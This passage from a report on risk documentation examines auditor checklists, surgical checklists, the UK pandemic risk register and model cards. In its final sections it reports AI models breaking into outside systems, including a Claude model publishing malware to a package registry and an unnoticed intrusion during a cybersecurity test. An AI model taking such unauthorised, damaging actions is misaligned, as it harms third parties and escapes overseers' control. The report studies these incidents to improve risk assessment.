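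The results suggest that completing the form had more effect on users than the answers they gave. On average, they marked about two of the 14 patent items and nearly three of the 11 contract items as undisclosed, often wrongly, and the number they marked did not correlate with their ratings. This is evidence against the natural explanation that a clean checklist reassures people, although with so few users, a modest correlation could have gone undetected.

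The researchers also varied whether the auditors' client was the company's management or an independent audit committee. Auditors working for management were the strictest group when they had no checklist and the most lenient when they had one. The client made no significant difference on average, but the checklist had a significantly larger effect when the client was management. Van Rinsum and colleagues think the checklist gave auditors a justification for the conclusion their client would prefer.

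This result bears on commercial pressure as a rival explanation for missed risks. Pressure and paperwork worked together in this experiment, so the leniency can't be attributed to just one of them. However, each of the four groups had only about 14 people, and the cases had no single right answer, so the leniency was not necessarily a mistake. The auditors noticed little of this influence. In every group they reported, on average, that they had looked critically at the accounting and felt comfortable with their judgment.

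### When last year's answers are already there

Many organisations start a new assessment by copying the old one. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, measured how this affects accuracy. They recruited 111 junior auditors from several firms, with an average of 14 months' experience. Each auditor read about a client's current circumstances and rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Since the previous year, eight of the risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same.

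Half the auditors received a form pre-filled with last year's ratings and evidence, and the other half received a blank form. Everyone could consult last year's work in a separate file, so both groups had the same information. Half of each group also received an extra instruction, described below. The table gives the average number of correct ratings. For the risks that had changed, a rating counted as correct if it moved in the right direction.

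| Form | Changed risks, out of 14 | Unchanged risks, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Pre-filled, with instruction | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank, with instruction | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors given pre-filled forms missed about two and a half more of the 14 changes, but correctly rated almost one and a half more of the five risks that had not changed. Whether a firm should pre-fill its forms therefore depends on what share of its risks have changed. At these accuracy rates, the pre-filled form would give more correct ratings overall unless more than about 62% of the risks had changed, which happens to few businesses in a year.

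But this calculation weights all errors equally. Missing a new danger usually does more harm than raising a false alarm about an old one, and most errors made with the pre-filled form involved something new. Auditors might also behave differently if they expected few changes.

Bonner and Majors propose three reasons why people keep a default (the answer that stands if they do nothing). People may think, at least when they are unsure, that whoever supplied the form approves of the old answer. They may expect to regret an error more if they made it by changing the answer than by leaving it alone. And keeping the old answer is less work, because an auditor who decides a 3 is now too low still has to choose between 4 and 5.

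The extra instruction addressed all three. It said that the firm's leaders wanted auditors to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct" and not worry about the exact number. It also explained that spotting an increased risk makes the audit more likely to catch errors, and spotting a decreased one saves time. In an earlier experiment, Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018) reminded auditors to be sceptical and not rely on previous audits, but this did not work.

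With the new instruction, auditors using the pre-filled form identified nearly two more changes, and did about as well as auditors using a blank form without the instruction. Bonner and Majors slightly overstate this result when they conclude that the instruction fully removed the harm. Among auditors who received the instruction, those with blank forms still scored 0.85 higher. This gap was not statistically significant, but the evidence that the instruction had narrowed it was not especially firm either (p = 0.063 on a one-tailed test, the more lenient kind).

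The evidence for the three causes is weaker still. Pre-filling did more harm to auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure, which fits the first cause, and to those who cared less about accuracy, which fits the third. Answers to the questions about regret predicted nothing. The instruction combined several messages, and nobody can yet tell which of them produced its effect, so a firm that wanted to copy it would be safest copying all of it.

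### Where lists have helped

The best-known success for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated after, at eight hospitals in eight cities. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes during the same period may have contributed to the drop.

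When Ontario required hospitals to use surgical checklists, the benefit almost disappeared. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The surgeon Lucian Leape replied that the most likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist, despite what their hospitals reported.

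Leape may well be right, since ticking a box is much easier than getting a surgeon to stop and talk. But his explanation is too convenient if people use it only when a checklist fails, so someone has to measure use separately from results. A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) gives his explanation some support. They randomised the order in which surgical units at two hospitals adopted the checklist, with training beforehand, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain.

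Simulations avoid much of this dispute because researchers can watch what people do. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams handled some with a checklist for that emergency and others from memory. They missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

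Lists have also helped auditors with some tasks. As van Rinsum and colleagues report in their review of earlier work, Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006) found that auditors with a questionnaire on internal controls identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. (Internal controls are a company's own safeguards against error and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a payment.) Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1996) found that auditors estimated probabilities better with a checklist that helped them retrieve what they already knew. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) found that a checklist did not improve auditors' assessments of fraud risk, but a more advanced computer system helped them tell fraudulent cases from honest ones.

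A story can help auditors assess fraud risk better than a checklist can. In *Fraud Risk Assessment*, Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022) summarise two of their own experiments, in which some auditors read a one-page account of a real fraud and others used a traditional checklist. The stories improved experienced auditors' risk assessments and helped novices organise their knowledge more like experts. One of the Big Four firms changed its fraud training as a result. A story gives auditors fewer warning signs than a long checklist, but it shows how the signs fit together and why somebody would commit the fraud.

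*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a 2008 dissertation, supports the same conclusion. Auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt told them to connect the warning signs to the goals of the client's managers. Because the prompt was itself an oversight question, these results support asking better questions rather than asking none.

### Do lists help only with what is on them?

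One possible explanation for many of these results is that lists help people find the failures listed but make them worse at finding others. This fits the surgical simulations and internal-control questionnaires, where the lists included what people needed to check, and the pruned fault trees and disclosure checklist, where the important matter was missing.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on automation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight, with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid tended to miss events it failed to flag, and people without it caught more of them. The aid's alerts resemble checklist items in telling people where to look, though the two are not the same.

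However, the proposal doesn't explain two of the audit results. The red-flag questionnaires named the warning signs, and auditors who used them considered more signs but did worse at recognising fraud. Pre-filled forms also did harm, even though all 19 risks appeared on both versions.

A list helps when answering an item is enough to reveal the failure. For example, a "no" to "Do two people approve large payments?" identifies a weakness. By contrast, the answer to "Has the company changed auditors recently?" is only a clue, which an auditor has to weigh against many others. Red-flag questionnaires collect such clues without helping anyone combine them. The stories seem to provide that help. Pre-filled forms add a different problem because they supply the answer along with the question.

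This rule fits the studies partly because it was written after them, and other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. For example, the surgical simulations measured whether people carried out steps, while the fraud experiments measured their opinions. *Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality* offers some independent support for the first half of the rule. Auditors who knew of a specific warning sign asked more specific questions about it and worded them as though a problem existed. A named sign can therefore improve an inquiry when people treat it as a reason to ask more, though better questions don't necessarily uncover more problems.

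The experiments are stronger evidence than any accident inquiry for the general claim that questions influence what organisations record. People with the same information gave different answers because their forms differed. The experiments are also evidence against the claim that questions determine everything organisations record, since auditors whose forms already contained last year's answers still caught more than half of the changes.

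### What carries over to AI

A few studies have tested AI developers directly. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working on a problem that used a flawed dataset. Those given a datasheet, a structured document describing the dataset's origin and contents, were more likely to notice ethical problems in the data. In *Farsight* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested a tool that shows developers relevant news reports and AI-generated examples of harm while they write prompts for a new application. After using it, developers in a 42-person study were better at identifying harms on their own.

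In *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca and colleagues used a template that combines kinds of AI misbehaviour with the people it might affect. They asked crowd workers and a language model to complete the resulting scenarios, and collected 4,113 examples of harm across five uses of AI. The combined examples were more varied than those from either source alone. Nine professionals who tried the system said it showed them harms they would not have thought of, but noted that it could replace the task of imagining harms with the demanding one of reviewing them.

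The auditing evidence seems most useful when applied to that last comment. An impact assessment drafted by a language model is a pre-filled form, and the reasons for keeping a default apply to it at least as well as to last year's ratings. The reviewer may assume that the company trusts the tool, and agreeing is less work than rewriting. None of these three studies measured which harms people missed because a draft had left them out.

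The effect sizes probably don't carry over to AI safety teams. Van Rinsum's auditors worked alone for about 25 minutes on paper cases, whereas an AI safety team may argue for weeks and can run new tests on the model. Auditors can also draw on decades of known frauds. AI developers have less experience to draw on when a fault tree is missing a branch, so they could be closer to the students than to the mechanics. A new model may also differ from the last one in far more ways than a company changes in a year, which would make copying the old assessment riskier than in accounting.

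A developer could test much of this cheaply. It could plant ten faults in a model and give one group of reviewers a template that covers five of the faults, a second group a blank page, and a third an AI-written draft that covers the same five. It could then record which faults each group finds.

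## Risk registers: pandemic planning in Britain and the entry for AI

The British government has assessed possible national emergencies by a standard method since 2005. In 2020 the country suffered a kind of pandemic that officials had never scored, and a public inquiry later asked ministers, officials and scientists why. An inquiry has no control group, but this one shows in unusual detail how risk register entries affected what a government prepared for.

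### How the national assessment works

The UK Cabinet Office compiles a classified National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has also published an unclassified version, the National Risk Register. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, lists three questions behind any such assessment: what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what harm it would cause.

Each risk has a "lead government department", such as the health department for pandemics. The department describes the risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Officials score that scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. A likelihood of 5 means a chance above 25%, and the lower bands start at 5%, 1%, 0.2% and zero. They assess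 likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.

Scenarios also have to meet a minimum likelihood. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Some limit is unavoidable, and this one was low enough that a coronavirus pandemic would have met it if anyone had proposed one.

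### Two scenarios for infectious disease

Pandemic influenza was the government's top civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put its likelihood at 3% a year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. That is about 14% over five years. The government's risk assessments had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, called "emerging infectious disease".

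| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2014 assessment | 750,000 | 200 |
| Deaths, 2016 assessment | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| Deaths, 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties, 2019 assessment | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures, 2019 assessment | Left out | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The figures for emerging disease came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread much less widely than Covid-19. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had described an emerging disease as "likely", but added that "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The health department nevertheless based its scenario only on SARS, and the finished entry gave a figure of 200 deaths. The Inquiry called this a significant error, because it implied that a new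 disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

The last row of the table shows why so few people planned to stop a pandemic. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario on the grounds that their effect would depend on the virus. In the other scenario, they assumed that contact tracing would work. Neither scenario required anyone to work out how to trace and isolate cases once a disease was spreading across the country, or how many tests and staff that would take. The Inquiry found that the government had therefore not adequately considered the technology, skills and infrastructure it would need. Officials had also not assessed the side effects of measures such as lockdowns. In 2022 a government board called this a "significant gap", noting that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

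Hancock told the Inquiry that the register "explicitly assumed" large numbers of people would fall ill, and that it mentioned no action to prevent this. He had an obvious interest in blaming a document he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed, because he thought a government also needs a plan for when everything else fails.

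Other entries contained assurances that nobody had checked. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim documents from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

The Welsh Government had the opposite problem, a category that was too broad. Its 2019 corporate risk register grouped every kind of civil emergency under the term "disruption event" and did not address pandemic influenza specifically. Such a category nominally includes a pandemic, but it gives nobody a reason to order protective equipment. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh Government's most senior official, admitted that the risks were "too generalised" and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

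### Were the scenarios to blame?

A coronavirus pandemic seems much easier to foresee now than it did in 2019, but several people had already criticised the method by then, which is the Inquiry's best defence against hindsight bias. In 2010 Deirdre Hine warned, in her official review after the swine flu pandemic, that people might treat a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In October 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that departments used the assessment only "variably" for decisions about prevention. Walport, who told the Inquiry that he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record", raised the subject twice more in 2014.

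These warnings are evidence against the strong thesis that an organisation's questions determine what it records. Walport wrote to the prime minister to raise a missing question, and the method changed very little. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment called supporting decisions about prevention "admirable" but worried about reducing the document's "agility".

Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible Cabinet Office secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that no government can plan for everything. She said that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her office "did not realistically have the capacity". Experts across the West also agreed that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and the Inquiry accepts that it still is. Hammond's argument is a good reason not to plan for dozens of scenarios, but a weaker reason not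 to add one for a new disease that spreads as widely as influenza.

A lack of money is a competing explanation. Northern Ireland's health department recorded in 2018–19 that the health and care sector might be unable to cope with an emergency because of inadequate planning. Too little was done in response, and the Inquiry heard that the department lacked resources. Better scenarios might also have led to too little action elsewhere. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all relied on the UK government's method, so no part of the UK shows what planners with the same budgets would have done if they had asked different questions.

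### What the government changed

In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on a single scenario. It said its guidance already required departments to generate several, and promised to show them more prominently and state the assumptions behind them. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities. It also kept lead departments, which the Inquiry had wanted to abolish for emergencies affecting the whole of society, though it gave the Cabinet Office a larger role.

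A June 2025 progress update, also by the UK Government (2025), describes a more substantial change. Officials and the Royal Academy of Engineering had begun work on a pilot that would assess both impact and how well the country could respond, across a wider range of scenarios. The two disease entries don't cover the country's ability to respond.

The pandemic entry has changed too. The UK Government (2026), in a report on its resilience plan, acknowledges that the old scenario "had been based on influenza" and says planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. The 2026 register describes an unknown pathogen, "disease X", with a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. As in the old influenza scenario, half the population falls ill, although according to the guide the true figure could be higher or lower. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment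 (HSRA)* (2026) now contains more detailed work. According to the government's response, it uses several sets of planning assumptions, including some in which countermeasures reduce the harm.

### What the scores hide

Officials plot the scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Any such grid loses information. In a simple example, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each is divided into low, medium and high at one third and two thirds. A risk's expected loss, the average harm if the same situation arose many times, is its probability multiplied by its severity.

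Risk A has a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.66, which puts it in the cell for low probability and medium severity. Risk B has 0.34 for both, which puts it in the higher-rated cell for medium probability and medium severity. But A's expected loss is 0.32 × 0.66 = 0.211, and B's is 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.116, so a manager who starts with the higher-rated cell will deal with the smaller risk first.

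The next table gives the range of expected losses that each cell can contain.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 0–0.33 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.44–1 |
| Medium probability | 0–0.22 | 0.11–0.44 | 0.22–0.67 |
| Low probability | 0–0.11 | 0–0.22 | 0–0.33 |

The expected losses of two risks in the middle cell can differ by a factor of four, and most of the ranges overlap. Finer divisions would shrink the errors without removing them, because risks with equal expected losses lie along a curve, which the edges of rectangular cells can't follow.

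The risk analyst Tony Cox made the general case against risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). According to a summary by Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% in some cases. He also found that when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can rank them less accurately than chance would.

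The same grid can also produce the second finding. Suppose every risk's probability and severity add to 0.5. A risk with 0.25 for each falls in the lowest cell, and its expected loss is 0.0625. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.05 falls in a higher cell, though its expected loss is only 0.0225. The grid ranks the two in the wrong order, as it does whenever one risk is in the lowest cell and the other is outside it, so tossing a coin would give better rankings. Real risks rarely fit this pattern exactly, but Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that mixtures of frequent small risks and rare large ones are quite common.

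Talbot objects that Cox's paper used a poor table of consequences and no proper descriptions of likelihood, but he concedes that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. Clearer descriptions would help people agree on which cell a risk belongs in, but they would not change the multiplication. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of matrices, offers a better defence when it notes that people favour them when they have little or no data. If nobody knows whether a probability is 0.1 or 0.5, the difference between 0.211 and 0.116 means little. The British government, however, defends its standard scales as a way to "compare different threats accurately", and Cox's results count most strongly against that use.

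For pandemics, relying on one scenario probably hid more of the risk than the grid did. If 95 of every 100 outbreaks of new diseases killed 200 people each and the other five killed 200,000 each, the average would be 10,190 deaths per outbreak, about 51 times the figure in a scenario based on the usual case. Even a perfectly accurate score for that scenario would leave out 98% of the expected deaths.

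### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported. That edition separated "chronic" risks, including AI and climate change, from the rest following a recommendation from the Royal Academy of Engineering, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. The government now defines acute risks as distinct events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life.

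The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It gives none of them a likelihood or impact score, on the grounds that the usual scoring is less effective for systemic, lasting problems. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race between countries, and a diagram adds that advanced AI might help someone design a biological weapon. The entry warns that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but it does not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It also lists measures against AI risks, though the document's introduction says such examples "may not represent current government policy".

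In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department kept a separate AI risk register, which did include loss of control.

The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. According to its guide, it contains 95 risks, and AI remains a chronic one. AI is also included as a factor that can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) reports seven additions, including cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" that draws on the worldwide CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024. None of the additions that the government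 describes is an AI emergency. The classified assessment may go further because, according to the guide, the public version omits some highly sensitive subjects.

Each way of classifying AI gives different people different work.

| How officials classify AI | Question they answer | Who answers it | What planning follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acute risk of its own | What is the worst plausible AI emergency, and how likely is it in the next two or five years? | A lead department for that emergency | An emergency plan and, if the impact is catastrophic, a central plan with Cabinet Office leadership |
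| A factor in another risk | How does AI make this event more likely or more harmful? | The department responsible for the other risk | Changes to the plan for that event |
| A chronic risk | How might AI's effects develop over many years? | The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which wrote the analysis | An unscored assessment with examples of possible measures |

Britain currently uses the second and third. The second at least gives AI a place in emergency planning, because departments must show how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute risks they own. But a department that asks how AI helps attackers may not think of an attack that no person ordered. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the days before the 2026 register came out. A larger incident of that kind would be hard to classify, because the register's cyber attacks are malicious acts and its digital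 resilience failure is based on an accidental outage.

The third category fits some AI harms well, such as a gradual loss of jobs, but it is a poor fit for sudden harms, which the government considers possible. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister in the science department, told Parliament in March that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress".

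The government's best argument for not having an acute AI entry is that it plans for consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. A hospital that loses power needs a generator whether the cause is a storm or an AI system. This approach is sensible for recovery, but the influenza plans also concentrated on consequences and left out how to stop the disease. The equivalent questions for AI include how officials would learn that a developer had lost control of a model, and who could order the developer to shut it down. The science department may well ask these questions in its own register, but under current rules the Cabinet Office is only certain to share the lead on risks that the national assessment rates as catastrophic.

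### Other registers

The United States also treats AI partly as a factor in other dangers. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. The assessment left out disinformation. Four months later, British officials added interference in democracy to their register, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists a deteriorating "online information space" among the causes they considered. The two documents have different purposes, and politics may explain the difference just as well as method.

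A large organisation can record being unable to use AI as a risk. NHS England's 2026 board paper *Risk management* lists an "innovation freeze" among the health service's operational risks, in case it cannot meet new rules for medical devices that use AI. Misdiagnosis by an AI device would need a different entry. The same paper says that board members had asked in March why the strategic register included cyber attacks but not a pandemic. The explanation was that the national register covers risks to the country, while NHS England's registers focus on the organisation.

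Scoring AI risks is difficult but possible. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts about 24 AI risks over the five years from 2025 to 2030. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so they could record a small chance of disaster as well as more typical outcomes. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual. On Britain's scale, a 10% chance over five years would score 4 for likelihood, the same as the next pandemic.

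That comparison needs caution because the survey counted either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, and the answers are opinions about events with few precedents. Offering five levels may also encourage people to assign a few percentage points to each, much as splitting a branch of a fault tree made it seem more important. British officials could still ask their own experts the same question about loss of control and publish how widely the answers differed.

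## Model cards: which sections developers fill in

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released AI model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages similar to the datasheets that accompany electronic components.

### A template about unequal errors

Mitchell and colleagues were mainly worried that AI models make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Nobody choosing such a system could have learned this from its documentation. People discovered the errors only after companies were already using the systems.

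The template has nine sections.

| Section | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and what type and version is it? |
| Intended use | What is it for, who is it for, and which uses are out of scope? |
| Factors | Across which groups, instruments or surroundings might its performance vary, and which of these did the developer test? |
| Metrics | Which measures of performance did the developer choose, and how much do the results vary? |
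| Evaluation data | Which data did the developer test it on, and why those? |
| Training data | Which data did it learn from, as far as the developer can share this? |
| Quantitative analyses | How did it perform on each factor, and on combinations of factors? |
| Ethical considerations | Does it involve sensitive data or matters of life and safety, and what harms might follow? |
| Caveats and recommendations | What else should users know, and which groups were missing from the test data? |

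The sections on factors and quantitative analyses are meant to show whether a model makes more errors for some groups than for others. Mitchell and colleagues use a failed 1976 lawsuit to explain why developers are asked to report results for combinations of factors, such as sex and race. Black women had accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring, and the judges reasoned that the company had hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in factory jobs. Asking about sex and race separately gave reassuring answers and did not reveal that Black women had no chance of a job.

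The example card for a smile detector shows that when the model classified somebody as smiling, it was wrong much more often about older men than about other groups. The test data had no labels for race or skin type, so Mitchell and colleagues couldn't check for the errors that had prompted the project. They recorded that gap under "Caveats and recommendations", the template's catch-all section.

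The template suits a model with one narrow job, such as spotting smiles, better than one that writes software and browses the web. A developer worried about fraud, or about a model breaking out of its test environment, would have to describe this under a general prompt about "risks and harms". That prompt does allow for uncertainty, since developers who can't determine how likely or large a harm is should write that they considered it and don't know.

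Model cards also come too late to be a good tool for deciding whether to release a model. Mitchell and colleagues intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks.

### Mostly training details

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

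| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they made their model but not how well it worked or where it failed. The most popular models had fuller cards, but more than half of those cards still lacked an evaluation section.

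A keyword search can miss a weakness that a developer discusses under an unusual heading, so these rates may be a little low. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found a far higher rate for evaluation, with over 90% of cards giving some performance metrics. The small sample and different categories probably explain much of the gap. About 60% of those cards covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs.

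Even the 2% rate for environmental impact overstates how often developers fill in that section. Automatic model-building tools had apparently written 542 of the 639 environmental sections, and without them the rate would be 0.3%. Answers are evidently much more common when they take no effort, which probably helps explain the other blanks too. A developer can copy training settings from the code, but has to go looking for limitations. Hugging Face's user research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

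Model cards arose from a concern that a model's errors can be concentrated in one group, but they now address it only partly. Liang and colleagues found that developers who reported test results tended to give one score for the whole test set, which can hide such errors.

Developers might write fuller model cards if doing so attracted more users. To test whether it does, a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, and compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch, slightly less than the 2.4% for the comparison models, and by 29% in the second (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%).

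Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have masked an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be chance. Downloads are also only a proxy, since people can download a model without reading about its limits.

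The new cards took about 40 minutes each to write, so lack of time is a weak excuse for leaving out what a developer already knows, though finding an unknown weakness would take much longer.

### Copied and empty risk sections

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face as of July 2024 for sections on risk. It found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%, down from 17% in 2022. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the default template's request for details of the risks unchanged. Others only pointed to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had any substantive risk information, and removing duplicates left 2,672.

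Developers sometimes have a reason to copy a risk section. Many adapt an existing model, whose faults may carry over, and Rao and colleagues suspect that they reuse the original's risk section. But a copied section can't cover faults that the adaptation introduced. The auditors whose forms were pre-filled with last year's ratings had similar difficulty with risks that had changed.

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers mentioned with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports.

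| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Faults and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers write about bias more than any other category of risk, as one would expect if the original template still influenced them. But most models on Hugging Face are language models, whose biases are well known, so developers might have focused on bias even without a template.

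The widest gap in the other direction is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Questions about a model's accuracy are unlikely to bring scammers to mind, because an image generator that produces a convincing fake face for a fraudster is working as designed. The incident figures are also skewed, though, because deepfake scams make better news stories than mislabelled photographs.

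### System cards and the incidents behind them

Developers of the most advanced models write far more. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 system card, puts the card's length at 319 pages. The commentator had gone through several earlier cards and passed quickly over whatever had not changed much. That is a sensible way to read such a long document, but it means an old problem gets less attention each time it reappears.

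Anthropic issued several system cards in 2026, and many headings recur across them. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the dangers named in Anthropic's safety policy, hacking skills, alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and the model's own welfare, and adds a section on users' experiences. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 also covers hacking, along with harmful requests, mental health, child safety, bias, and safety when the model acts as an agent.

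Bias was central to the original template but no longer is. In the Mythos Preview card, bias tests are in an appendix that starts on page 218, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary. Categories in the same appendix also changed from earlier cards. Anthropic added one for illegal drugs, separated eating disorders from suicide and self-harm, and merged two categories of child sexual exploitation. Splitting a category lets readers see a decline in one part that an improvement in the other would have masked. Merging two can hide such a decline, and either change makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors.

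An incident almost certainly prompted one section of the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on what was new in the card, lists a section on the model's "propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries", which are online libraries from which programmers install shared code. Two months earlier, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) had reported that Mythos 5 published malware on one of these registries and compromised a security company.

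The new question is reasonable but very narrow. A later model could do similar damage through another kind of website, and a test about package registries would not reveal it. Accident investigators also tend to fix the particular cause they found.

Earlier cards had also missed an incident that was already in Anthropic's records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into an outside system, in addition to the three the company had disclosed in July. It happened in January, during a cybersecurity test, but nobody noticed until August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. In between, Anthropic published system cards for at least four models. Their cybersecurity sections concentrated on how well a model could hack, and a hacking score doesn't show whose computer the model hacked. Once staff had a specific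 question, they searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The incidents also changed an existing risk assessment. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, which had mistakenly put alignment risk at "low" instead of "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its assessment to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

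### What companies keep to themselves

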